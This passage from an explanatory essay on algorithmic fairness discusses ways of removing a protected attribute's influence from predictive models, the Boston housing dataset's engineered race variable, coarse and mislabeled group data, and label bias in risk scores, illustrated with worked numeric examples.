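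With race in the regression, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same recorded features. Removing race slightly changed some of the other weights. The reduction in risk for being ten years older rose from 2.6 points to 2.8, and the reduction for a drink-driving charge rose from 6.4 points to 7.2.

Yang and Dobbie tried a second method, which they call "minorities-as-whites". They fitted a model to white defendants only and used it for everyone. In the wage example, this would mean applying the favoured group's rule, 10 + 2x, to both groups. The slope is the same as with averaging out, but every prediction is 2 higher because no one bears any of the penalty. If the employer's prejudice caused the penalty, 10 + 2x is the better estimate of a fair wage.

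They then simulated releasing the half or the 70% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the sample.

| Model | Black share of those released (half released) | Missed court (half released) | Black share of those released (70% released) | Missed court (70% released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.61% | 8.35% | 69.01% | 10.13% |
| Race deleted | 69.49% | 8.38% | 71.83% | 10.20% |
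| Race averaged out | 70.40% | 8.40% | 72.20% | 10.23% |
| Fitted to white defendants | 70.29% | 8.42% | 71.75% | 10.29% |

Averaging out race led to the release of a larger share of Black defendants than deleting it did, with almost no increase in missed court dates. But when half the defendants were released, deletion alone accounted for 5.9 of the 6.8 percentage points by which that share differed between the model with race and the averaged-out one. Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effects in common risk scores substantial, but their own results suggest that these effects were modest in New York.

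They estimate that averaging out would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than deletion, with 76 more missed court dates. Both figures appear to be about double what they should be. They match the differences in the table multiplied by all 379,048 cases that reached a bail hearing, but in this scenario the city releases defendants in only half of those cases.

Yang and Dobbie fit a model to white defendants because biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' records of past crimes and rearrests. This keeps biased records from affecting the model's weights, but a Black defendant's prediction is still based on his own record, so extra arrests from heavier policing still affect his score. When 70% of defendants were released, the share of Black men released was slightly smaller under this model than under simple deletion.

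The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that averaging out fails with some machine-learning methods. She used the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weights and sets some to zero. The lasso kept race when trained on some random samples of the data and dropped it on others. If the lasso drops the group column in the wage example, m(x, a) no longer depends on a, so averaging over a changes nothing and the result is the same as deleting the column. A builder can prevent this by leaving the group column's weight out of the shrinking.

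Yang and Dobbie propose a different fix. They would subtract from each input the part that race predicts, as Kusner and colleagues did with the law students' scores, and give the algorithm what is left. They describe this as essentially the same procedure, but it gives different predictions to people of different races with the same schooling. This breaks their own rule that people who differ only in race should get the same prediction.

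### Separate cut-offs

With group-specific thresholds, the builder keeps the attribute in the model and selects a person if

m(x, a) ≥ tₐ,

where tₐ is the cut-off for group a. To set the cut-offs, the builder decides what share of each group to select, ranks the members of each group by their predictions, and goes down each list until that share is filled. The decision-maker needs to know each new person's group.

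Suppose that the employer in the wage example ranks applicants by predicted wage and takes half of them, and that schooling follows a bell curve within each group.

| Rule | Years needed, favoured group | Years needed, penalised group | Selected, favoured group | Selected, penalised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group in the model, one cut-off | 12 | 14 | 84% | 16% |
| Group deleted or averaged out, one cut-off | 13 | 13 | 69% | 31% |
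| Group in the model, separate cut-offs for equal shares | 14 | 12 | 50% | 50% |

The separate cut-offs in the last row are predicted wages of 38 and 30. Changing them to 36 and 32 would select the same people as averaging out.

When labels are prejudiced, cut-offs that select an equal share of each group let the builder cancel a penalty that lowers everyone in a group by the same amount, without knowing its size. Such a penalty does not change people's order within the group. The same people would be at the top of the penalised group's list whether the employer had docked the group 4 points or 10.

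But equal shares also cancel the difference in schooling, whether or not the builder wants that. To remove only the penalty, the builder has to set the cut-offs exactly 4 apart, which requires knowing that the penalty is 4. Changing a cut-off also can't correct a bad ranking. If managers marked down only the women who worked part-time, those women will rank too low among women, and a lower cut-off for all women will mostly admit other women ahead of them.

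Using separate cut-offs for different groups suits yes-or-no decisions, but not insurance pricing, which has no cut-off to adjust. Yang and Dobbie favor separate cut-offs on statistical grounds but doubt that American courts would allow them.

### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed it as one of several ways to prepare data before fitting a model. Each case with group a and label y gets the weight

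w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y).

The top of the fraction is how common that combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. For example, groups A and B might each have 50 people, with 30 favourable labels in A and 10 in B. If labels were unrelated to group, each group would have 20.

| Group and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
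|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| A, unfavourable | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| B, favourable | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| B, unfavourable | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

The builder then trains a model on the weighted cases, usually without the group column, which is needed to calculate the weights but not to make predictions. If the learning algorithm cannot use weights, the builder can draw a new sample in which cases appear in proportion to their weights.

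How well this works depends on the other features. Suppose the only other feature is neighbourhood, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, regardless of label. Before weighting, 52% of people in the north have favourable labels, compared with 28% in the south. Weighting brings both figures to 40%, so the model does not favour either neighbourhood and the proxy effect disappears.

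Another example replaces neighbourhood with a test that, in both groups, 80% of people with favourable labels and 20% of the rest pass. Of the 44 people who pass, 32 (73%) have favourable labels, and weighting the cases does not change that percentage. A model that selects everyone who passes will still choose 56% of group A and 32% of group B. The gap remains because reweighting balances only the training data, not the population to which the builder applies the model.

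This is the right result if the test measures real ability and the labels are accurate. If prejudice produced the labels, reweighting leaves every false label in place. It counts the 10 successful people in group B as 20 but does not identify the people who should have succeeded. If the managers turned down everyone in group B who had studied abroad, the extra weight goes to people who studied at home. Reweighting also makes the model more sensitive to chance patterns in those 10 records. Yang and Dobbie cite Kamiran and Calders's finding that reweighting and related methods reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy compared with deletion. A builder should still check the weighted model's selection rates before relying on it.

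### Does the group's weight measure discrimination?

Averaging out the group feature removes everything the model attributes to the group. This is the right way to correct for discrimination only if the weight on the group measures discrimination, which a regression cannot establish.

Suppose the employer in the wage example is not prejudiced and pays 2 + 2x + z, where z is years of experience. The favoured group averages 8 years of experience and the penalised group 4, and experience is unrelated to schooling within each group. If the records do not include experience, the regression again gives 10 + 2x − 4a. No statistical test on these columns can distinguish this employer's fitted averages from the prejudiced employer's. Averaging out then predicts wages that are on average 2 too high for the penalised group and 2 too low for the favoured group.

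Lindholm and colleagues warn that when an insurer leaves out a real predictor of claims, some customers subsidise others, and those who pay too much may leave. They also say their method does not try to correct for injustice. It would work the same way if "woman" and "man" were swapped in the smoking table.

The 3.5-point weight on race in New York is equally ambiguous. It could reflect discrimination or causes missing from the court records, such as jobs that make it hard to attend a hearing. The data also cover only defendants whom judges released. If judges used stricter standards for one race, the released defendants would differ in ways that affect the weight. This ambiguity doesn't change Yang and Dobbie's approach, because they want race to play no part in the prediction whatever the reason for its weight, but someone who wants to undo past discrimination needs to know that reason.

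One check is to add plausible causes to the model and see whether the weight on the group shrinks. If the records included experience, that weight would fall to zero for the unprejudiced employer. But a smaller weight does not prove that an employer is unprejudiced. If the employer refuses to promote members of one group, adding job title will also shrink the weight, because job title reflects the discrimination. Evidence from outside the records is more convincing, such as a second manager's ratings of the same work, made without knowing who did it.

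*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends a related check, in which the builder adds the protected attribute to a model that lacks it and looks for changes in the other weights. Such changes are evidence that those features were acting as proxies, but they don't show whether the group's weight comes from prejudice or from a cause missing from the model.

Averaging out does the most damage when the weight on the group is a correction. In the job-performance example, 10 + 2x + 4a, the groups perform equally well, and deletion created a false gap of 3.2 between them. Averaging out predicts 12 + 2x for everyone, which widens the false gap to 4. The gap is larger because averaging out removes the whole bonus, while deletion lets the weight on experience absorb a little of it.

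In the red-car example, averaging out the group's weight would restore the whole overcharge. When an input is biased and the labels are sound, the builder should keep the attribute at prediction time. When the labels are biased and the bias lowers a whole group by about the same amount, averaging it out is a good remedy. If both the input and the labels are biased, the builder needs an outside estimate of at least one of the biases.

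### The gap that remains

In the original wage example, averaging out leaves a gap of 4 because the penalised group has two fewer years of schooling. That difference may also come from discrimination, for example if the authorities gave the group worse schools or kept its children out of good ones. The wage records could not show this. The method takes schooling as given and tests only whether the employer paid equally for it.

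Yang and Dobbie would not correct such a gap. Once a model is free of race's direct and proxy effects, they regard the remaining differences as warranted by definition. One argument for this view is that the employer did not cause the difference in schooling. If schooling makes people more productive, a model that leaves out this difference will mispredict what workers can do, and the employer or other applicants will bear the burden of somebody else's discrimination. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference in schooling is due to discrimination.

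Supporters of correcting the gap reply that a race-neutral model can still pass the harm on. When people whom the schools failed are paid less, their children also have less, so the disadvantage continues without further prejudice. Critics make a similar argument about criminal records that reflect biased policing. Yang and Dobbie sympathise, but say that they know of no systematic way to adjust for mismeasured records and that the only real solution is to find better inputs.

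Correcting an inflated arrest record would make a prediction more accurate. Correcting for an unjustly short education would make the prediction less accurate about the present, but possibly fairer as a basis for a decision.

The correction can be partial. If a historian could show that discrimination caused one of the penalised group's two missing years, the builder could add 2 to each member's prediction and reduce the gap from 4 to 2. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a more general method by Araiza Iturria and colleagues that separates the routes by which a protected attribute affects an outcome. With such a method, a builder could remove the effect that runs through schooling and keep the effect that runs through, say, choice of occupation. Someone still has to draw the causal diagram and decide which routes are unfair. *Impartial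 Predictive Modeling* describes the research literature as at an impasse over which differences count as explainable and which as discrimination.

Whether to keep the feature also depends on what the prediction is for. In the American unemployment scheme that Pope and Sydnor studied, people predicted to struggle to find work get help with their job search. If employers discriminate against a group, its members will take longer to find jobs, and removing that effect from the model would make them look less in need of help than they are. But an employer who used a similar model to decide whom to hire would be treating the effects of that discrimination as a reason to reject them.

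## What goes wrong when the feature is stored in a distorted form?

Every correction described so far depends on an accurate group column, but many real columns are inaccurate. Someone may have put the original values through a formula, merged several groups into one, or guessed people's groups from their names and addresses. The best-known example is a table of Boston house prices that teachers used for years to introduce regression.

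### A race column built for a study of air pollution

Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978), in *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, tried to measure how much people would pay for cleaner air. Nobody sells clean air directly, so they studied house prices, assuming that buyers pay more for a home with cleaner air than for an otherwise identical one. Their data covered 506 census tracts (small areas used by the US census) in and around Boston in 1970. They predicted the median value of owner-occupied homes from the level of nitrogen oxides and 12 other features, such as the number of rooms, the crime rate and the distance to jobs. In an average tract, one more part per hundred million of nitrogen oxides was associated with a $1,613 lower median home value.

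They needed the other features because polluted areas differ from clean ones in other ways. When they left out the share of "lower status" residents, their estimate of what federal car-emission controls were worth to the average household rose from $83 to $105 a year, because the regression attributed some of the effect of class to pollution. The Black share of residents was correlated with both nitrogen oxides (0.31) and house values (−0.30), so they included it to reduce the risk of the same mistake.

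Harrison and Rubinfeld did not use the Black share as it stood. They expected prices to fall as the share rose from a low level, "if Blacks are regarded as undesirable neighbors by Whites". At very high shares they expected prices to be higher again because of market discrimination. The usual explanation is that Black families who are shut out of most areas have to compete for homes in the few that remain. This was not far-fetched, as studies of New Haven and St. Louis in the late 1960s had found racial markups of about 8%. To get a curve that falls and then rises, they squared the distance between the Black share, b, and 63%. The version of the data that later users received multiplies the result by 1,000:

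B = 1000(b − 0.63)²

B is 396.9 in a tract with no Black residents, falls to 0 in a tract that is 63% Black, and rises to 136.9 in one that is entirely Black.

Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for the 63%. They took much more care over pollution, trying a range of exponents and finding that the square of the nitrogen oxide level fitted best. For race, they fixed the shape of the curve in advance and used the regression to estimate only its weight. The weight was positive and statistically significant, but the upturn beyond 63% was an assumption that the data could have done little to test. *Revisiting the Boston data set* (Bivand, 2017) uses 489 of the tracts, in which the median share of Black residents was 1% and the mean was 6%.

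### The argument over removing the data

Scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, included the Boston data as a practice dataset. Reina (2017), in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, asked the library's developers to switch to house prices from Ames, Iowa. He called the race column "incredibly racist" and pointed out that the Ames data had more than five times as many examples and seven times as many features.

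Andreas Mueller, a core developer, replied that too many tutorials relied on the Boston data. He added that without data on ethnicity, nobody could make sure that automated decisions were free of past human bias, though he conceded that the dataset's creators were arguably not doing this. Reina answered that American businesses may not use ethnicity in decisions at all, and that credit scorers try to remove even its proxies. The claim about what businesses may do was too broad, at least if Kim is right that many uses of race in designing a model do not count as discrimination.

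Others on the mailing list also defended the data. Sean Violante argued that unless researchers measure the ethnic make-up of an area, they cannot rule out that it distorts their estimate of pollution's effect. Jacob Schreiber wrote that having such features and handling them properly can help stop a model from picking up unfair biases through other columns, and that beginners benefit from meeting the problem early. Varoquaux (2017), one of the library's founders, agreed that hiding data about inequality does not fix it, and refused the request to remove the Boston data.

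Nunez-Iglesias (2017) gave the best reply to the teaching argument, saying that none of the library's own tutorials mentioned the race column, let alone its ethics. Mueller, Schreiber and Varoquaux were also defending data on race in general, and none of them discussed the formula.

A user named J. Sykes raised the formula in January 2020, according to Fairlearn, a fairness library that later included the dataset. By October, scikit-learn's developers had stopped using the data in their own examples and tests. One of them, Olivier Grisel, leaned towards keeping the dataset and adding a paragraph about its ethical problem. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, liked this idea but wanted a warning whenever someone loaded the data. Adrin Jalali (2020) expected most people to ignore a warning, whereas removal would force them to change something. He added that anyone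 who wanted the data could still download it elsewhere. Grisel (2020) worried that removal would break books and tutorials that are slow to update.

The developers eventually marked the data for deletion in scikit-learn version 1.0 and removed it in version 1.2. They justified this in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* by saying that Harrison and Rubinfeld had "engineered a non-invertible variable" on the assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices, and had not adequately shown that the assumption was valid. The complaint about evidence is fair, but Harrison and Rubinfeld blamed discrimination in the market, not self-segregation.

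### What the formula loses

A *non-invertible transform* is a formula that gives the same output for different inputs, so that the original value cannot be recovered. Squaring is the standard example, since 3 and −3 both give 9. Working backwards from B gives

b = 0.63 ± √(B/1000).

When B is above 136.9, the plus sign gives a share of more than 100%, so only the minus sign can be right. One of the first rows in the file has a B of 392.83, so 0.3% of residents must have been Black. When B is between 0 and 136.9, both answers are possible. The last column below uses Harrison and Rubinfeld's estimated weight to show how much lower predicted house values are than in a tract with no Black residents, other things being equal.

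| B | Black share of residents | Difference in predicted house value |
|---|---|---|
| 396.9 | 0% | none |
| 280.9 | 10% | −4.1% |
| 136.9 | 26% or 100% | −8.9% |
| 100 | 31% or 95% | −10.1% |
| 16.9 | 50% or 76% | −12.8% |
| 0 | 63% | −13.3% |

So the transformation is non-invertible only for tracts that are between 26% and 100% Black. The mean Black share in Bivand's data is 6%, so these can be at most a quarter of the tracts. For all the others, anyone can calculate the Black share up to rounding. But the affected tracts include every one with a Black majority.

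The census offers another way to recover the original values, because a published figure for a tract shows which of the two answers is right. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* reports that a researcher, M. Carlisle, tried this and could not match every value of B to the census. Known errors in the file may be part of the reason. The plain feature is still available. Bivand used the Black percentage of each tract instead of B, and spData's *Corrected Boston Housing Data*, a version for the statistical language R, includes a recomputed Black share for each tract. A builder whose distorted column has no public source could not recover or replace the values this way.

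### Does the distortion justify dropping race?

Suppose an auditor has only B and wants to know whether a model undervalues homes in majority-Black tracts. A B below 16.9 always means a Black majority, because both Black population shares that could give that value are between 50% and 76%. If B is between 16.9 and 136.9, the tract could be either 26% to 50% Black or 76% to 100% Black, so the auditor can't identify the most heavily Black tracts.

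Whether B also prevents a correction depends on the shape of the effect. Suppose prejudice lowered the typical home's value by $100 for every percentage point of Black residents. The typical home would have lost $3,100 in a tract that was 31% Black and $9,500 in one that was 95% Black. A model that has only B must make the same correction for both. If the two kinds of tract are equally common and otherwise alike, the best single correction is $6,300, which is $3,200 too much for the first and $3,200 too little for the second.

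If the effect of race followed Harrison and Rubinfeld's curve, B would contain all the information needed to correct for it. Tracts that were 31% and 95% Black would have lost the same share of their value, and a model builder could average out B as easily as any other column. The case for using B this way therefore depends on the curve being right. Fairlearn finds that Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no evidence for the parabola or its turning point.

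Even with the right curve, B would mix two injustices, so no one could use it to correct for only one of them. In a tract that is 31% Black, the supposed cause of the lower price is white buyers' prejudice, which hurts current homeowners. At 95%, the curve also includes a markup that hurts Black families trying to buy.

All of this counts against B, and none of it counts against keeping race in an undistorted form. Expanding the formula gives

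B = 1000b² − 1260b + 396.9,

so a builder who has the plain share can put b and b² into a regression as separate features. The regression then estimates a weight for each, and the curve can turn at 20% or 90%, or not at all. Putting in B instead forces the two weights into a fixed ratio, which is how the 63% becomes impossible to question. A builder should store the raw value and apply any formula later, when others can check it or replace it.

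Fairlearn also makes a broader objection, that models trained on the data will learn the systemic racism encoded in B and reproduce it in their predictions. But if racism affected Boston's house prices, the prices would reflect it even without a race column, and a model could also learn its effects from the plain share of Black residents. Fairlearn is more convincing when it distinguishes two uses of the data. Harrison and Rubinfeld needed race as a control to estimate the weight on pollution, whereas a student practising on the data uses it only to make predictions more accurate.

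ISLP's *Boston Data*, a textbook dataset, keeps the Boston prices and the lower-status column but has no race column. Fairlearn warns that class can then serve as a proxy for race. However, the correlation between the two in the original study was only 0.31, so class alone would account for about a tenth of the variation in the Black share.

Removing the whole dataset was a reasonable choice for scikit-learn, because few of its users were studying race and a practice dataset is easy to replace, for example with housing data from Ames, Iowa. A lender or a hospital can't replace the data on its own customers or patients with data on other people.

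### Categories that are too broad

Merging groups is also a non-invertible transform. If a hospital records both Chinese and Indian patients as "Asian", nobody can recover the original answers from the column.

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much broad racial categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform. They used records of 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to one Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves in broad or finer terms, which gave four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and White) and 26 finer ones. The researchers tested two existing risk scores and three models of their own, which predicted whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care within 12 hours, or would return within 72 hours of going home.

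The researchers compared how much their own models' performance varied among the four broad groups with how much it varied among the finer groups inside each one. Across three outcomes and four measures of performance, the variation inside the broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 comparisons, in some cases more than twice as large. The pattern remained when the researchers cut the broad groups down to about the size of the finer ones. They needed this check because small groups give noisier estimates, which could have produced the result on their own.

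One cause was a difference in base rates. Brazilian patients, whom the study's scheme counts as White, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole. The model missed more of the Brazilians who needed admission and wrongly flagged fewer of those who didn't. The same information could also indicate different risks in different groups. Nurses give each arriving patient an urgency score from 1 to 5, and in three of the four broad groups, the link between that score and death or intensive care differed among the finer groups.

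Broad categories can undermine a correction as well as an audit. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research that found diabetes to be nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients. Suppose the true rates are 20% and 10%, and a model can adjust only for "Asian". The hospital had 859 Indian and 4,027 Chinese patients, so the best single figure for both groups is 11.8%. That figure is 1.8 points too high for the Chinese patients and 8.2 points too low for the Indian patients. An auditor who checked only the combined group would find the model perfectly calibrated.

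Finer categories only partly fix the problem. Adding a column for the finer group to an ordinary regression raises or lowers the scores of everyone in that group together. This can correct the group's average score, but as Movva and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the ranking of patients within the group. If the urgency score is a poor guide for Korean patients, the model needs a separate weight on that score for them, and the data included only 500 Korean patients to estimate it from. Most patients, including 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients, gave only a broad answer. The arithmetic of merging groups applies to any dataset, but the study covers a single hospital, so its findings about particular groups may not hold elsewhere.

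### Wrong and guessed labels

A column can have the right categories but record some people in the wrong ones. The simplest case is random error. Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size, and one applicant in ten has the wrong group on file. Each recorded group then includes some members of the other, so the recorded approval rates are 68% and 52%, and an auditor sees a gap of 16 points instead of 20. For groups of equal size, if a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, the visible gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. An auditor who knows e can divide by 1 − 2e to recover the true gap.

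Random errors also weaken corrections. If a tenth of the group labels in the wage example are wrong, a regression estimates the penalty as 2.94 instead of 4, and some of the missing penalty moves into the weight on education, which rises from 2 to 2.17. Averaging out the group then leaves a predicted gap of 4.33, compared with 4 when the labels are correct and 4.8 when the column is deleted. The errors therefore remove about two-fifths of the benefit of keeping the column. If half the labels are wrong, the column contains no information, and keeping it has the same result as deleting it.

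When a company guesses which group people belong to, its errors are rarely random. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants. Half of the Black applicants live in a mostly Black area, where the lender approves 40% of them. The other half live in a mixed area with all the white applicants, and the lender approves 60% of them. A program that predicts race from address labels everyone in the mixed area as white. The recorded approval rates are then 40% for Black applicants and 67% for white applicants, a gap of 27 points instead of 20. With different approval rates, the same program could make the gap look too small. To correct the estimate, an auditor has to know which applicants are mislabeled as well as how many.

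Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested how well fairness methods cope with random errors in recorded sex. They compared 14 methods: two ordinary models, seven fairness methods that assume correct group labels, three designed to tolerate wrong labels, and two that never see the group. The models predicted public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. The researchers switched each person's recorded sex with a probability raised in steps from 10% to 90%, repeated each test ten times, and judged the results using the original labels.

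The three methods designed for wrong labels were not consistently better than the rest. One did well throughout, but the other two were often inaccurate. Two methods that assume correct labels held up well, including reweighting, which had no special protection against errors. On three of the four tasks, the gap between women and men in the two ordinary models changed as the errors increased. The exception was law school admission, where the models gave sex little weight.

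These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Ghosh and colleagues scored each model by averaging the differences between women and men in false-positive rate and true-positive rate, which can cancel out. If women's false-positive rate was 10 points higher than men's and their true-positive rate 10 points lower, the model would get a perfect score of zero while treating women worse on both counts. The noise is also greatest when 50% of the group labels are wrong. When 90% are wrong, the column is almost as informative as when 10% are wrong, but with the group names swapped.

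Adversarially reweighted learning does not use group data. It trains a second network to find the kinds of cases that the main model often gets wrong, then gives those cases more weight. Surprisingly, its fairness scores on three of the four tasks were comparable to those of methods that used sex, and the researchers found no obvious proxy for sex that could explain this. Ghosh and colleagues still advise companies without reliable group data against giving up on such data altogether. The researchers could only tell that the method worked by checking its results against people's recorded sex, and a company would need the same data to notice if the method stopped working.

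## Can more information make a model's decisions less fair?

Some economists argue that a builder who wants fairer decisions should give the model every available feature, including race. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) call the effort to blind algorithms to race misleading and possibly harmful. They argue that a preference for fairness should change the decisions based on a model's predictions, for example through group-specific thresholds, but not the predictions themselves. In a college admissions example, they found that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

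Using race in a predictive model can help a college admit more students from a disadvantaged group and also pick better-prepared ones. A college that wants more of these students still has to choose which applicants to admit. If school grades and test scores predict college performance differently in different groups, a model that includes race ranks the applicants within each group more accurately.

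### A planner who uses everything

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, turned this argument into a theorem. They imagine a planner who fills a limited number of places, such as jobs or loans. The records give each person's group, other features, and a measured outcome, such as a performance review. The planner cares about a true outcome, such as productivity, which nobody has recorded. The planner wants to maximise

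welfare = sum, over everyone selected, of ψ × expected true outcome,

where ψ is a *welfare weight* that says how much the planner values the outcomes of that person's group. A planner who wants to favour a disadvantaged group gives it a larger weight.

The best policy is to multiply each person's expected true outcome by their group's weight and select the people with the highest results. If the weights are 1.25 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, a disadvantaged applicant with an expected productivity of 32 ranks level with an advantaged applicant at 40. A planner who cares more about equity lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off further, but still needs the best possible estimate of each person's productivity and so has no reason to withhold a feature from the model.

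Biased records do not change this conclusion. With enough data, the planner can use all the features to predict the measured outcome as accurately as possible, then convert the result into a prediction of the true outcome, using prior beliefs about how the two are related. In the wage example, the model predicts 10 + 2x − 4a. A planner who believes that prejudice accounts for the whole penalty adds 4 to the prediction for each member of the penalised group. The records would be useless only to a planner who believed that the measured outcome carried no information about the true one. Even a measure that fell as the true outcome rose would be useful, because the planner could reverse it.

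A planner with an extra feature can always ignore it, so the best decision with the feature is at least as good as the best decision without it. But this holds only if the planner makes the decisions and knows how the recorded outcome relates to the true outcome.

The planner's beliefs may need to be quite accurate. In the wage example, the gap without the penalty is 4, and deleting the group column gives 4.8. A planner who keeps the column and adds d points for the penalised group predicts a gap of 8 − d. Judged by the gap alone, this is better than deletion only if d is between 3.2 and 4.8. A planner who wrongly believed that prejudice explained only half the penalty would predict a gap of 6, which is worse than deleting the column.

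### Arrests and offending

Most builders skip the conversion and act on the predictions of a model trained on the recorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding an informative feature to such a model can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests when the court cares about crime.

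A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 people live in a heavily policed neighbourhood and 1,000 in a lightly policed one. In each, half the residents offend often and half offend occasionally, and these habits don't change over time. Each year, police arrest 80% of the frequent offenders and 40% of the occasional ones in the heavily policed neighbourhood, compared with 40% and 10% in the lightly policed one. A developer trains one model to predict next year's arrests from neighbourhood and last year's arrests, and another from last year's arrests alone.

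| Neighbourhood and last year's record | People | Share who offend often | Predicted chance of arrest, neighbourhood included | Predicted chance of arrest, neighbourhood left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, arrested | 600 | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| Heavily policed, not arrested | 400 | 25% | 50% | 32% |
| Lightly policed, arrested | 250 | 80% | 34% | 57% |
| Lightly policed, not arrested | 750 | 40% | 22% | 32% |

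Among people with the same record, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to be frequent offenders, because it takes less offending to get arrested there. But they are more likely to be arrested again. The model that uses neighbourhood predicts arrests correctly in every row, but it ranks the people least likely to offend often (25%) as higher risk than the people most likely to (80%).

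Suppose a court flags the 800 people with the highest scores. If the model includes neighbourhood, all 800 live in the heavily policed area, and 450 are frequent offenders. If the model leaves neighbourhood out, the court flags 800 of the 850 people who have an arrest, and about 565 are frequent offenders. Including neighbourhood therefore makes the decisions less accurate and puts the whole burden of being flagged on one neighbourhood, which in many cities would also mean one racial group.

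A court that knew the true arrest rates could still benefit from using neighbourhood. It would calculate each person's chance of being a frequent offender, shown in the third column of the table, and rank people by it. If it flagged only 250 people, it would choose those with an arrest in the lightly policed area, and 200 of them would be frequent offenders. The model without neighbourhood would find about 176, and the model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests would find 167. Rambachan and colleagues' theorem is about a court that can do this calculation.

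If the label were accurate, a model that includes area as a feature would give the heavily policed area a negative weight to offset the extra arrests. Here, policing also inflates the label, enough to make the weight positive.

### A rule for leaving features out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label is biased, a model builder should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. Including such a feature moves predictions in the wrong direction.

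The mathematics behind the rule implies a broader warning. Suppose the feature enters the model with a fixed weight c, and would have had the weight c* if the builder could have trained on the true outcome. Let v be the variance in the feature that the other features do not explain. Adding the feature then changes the mean squared error in predicting the true outcome by

v × c × (c − 2c*).

If c is positive, this is an increase in error whenever c* is less than half of c. A feature can therefore do harm even if its weight should be positive, because training on the biased label makes that weight far too large.

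The equations in a 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a simulated population in which heavier policing raises arrests. The researchers vary how strongly policing levels are correlated with people's behaviour. When the correlation is zero, neighbourhood gets a weight of 0.37 in predicting arrests but would get −0.08 in predicting behaviour. The weights have opposite signs until the correlation reaches about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out remains better until it reaches about 0.38. A builder who dropped neighbourhood only when the signs differed would therefore keep it between those two values, where it does harm.

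If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to any feature, more information still improves predictions in general. But *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) warns that in social science and health care, measurement errors are often correlated with membership in a protected group.

Nobody can calculate c* without data on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had data on rearrests but none on undetected crime, so they simulated whether each person reoffended, under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood affects offending. They compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. The smaller model ranked people better if those arrested in heavily policed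 areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

That exercise is a good way to test how much a choice of features depends on an assumption, but simulated crimes can't show which assumption is right for the county. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria for recognising label bias from a causal diagram, but the builder then has to justify the diagram.

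### Health costs and health needs

Sometimes researchers can get data on the true outcome. American health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The score predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for need. White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients because access to care is unequal. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were therefore less likely to get into the programmes than white patients who were just as ill. This disparity arose even though the score did not use race, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. Training a model on a more direct measure of need made it more accurate and more equitable.

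Zanger-Tishler and colleagues asked what a hospital could do if costs were the only label it had. They used a synthetic version of the data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted costs from 150 features, including past costs, race, sex and age, and the other from only the 128 features that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

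This is better evidence than the felony study because the measure of need comes from health records rather than the researchers' assumptions. But it is weak evidence about race alone, because the researchers removed race together with past costs, which are closely tied to future costs and probably caused much of the harm. The comparison supports dropping features that describe spending rather than sickness, but it does not show what would have happened if the hospital had kept the health features and added only race.

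### Choosing features before looking at the label

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel tried to turn the advice to leave features out into a usable method. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle and treated the admissions officers' scores (on a scale from 4 to 20) as correct. To simulate prejudice, they raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points, then trained models on the altered scores.

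The models received about 1,000 numbers that a commercial language tool had produced from each applicant's résumé, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation, but they did not receive gender as a feature. A separate model could identify an applicant's gender from these numbers with an AUROC of 99.6%. When the added prejudice was at its strongest, admitting the top 20% of applicants by predicted score would have let in almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the documents lowered the AUROC to 81%, which was still enough to pass on some of the prejudice.

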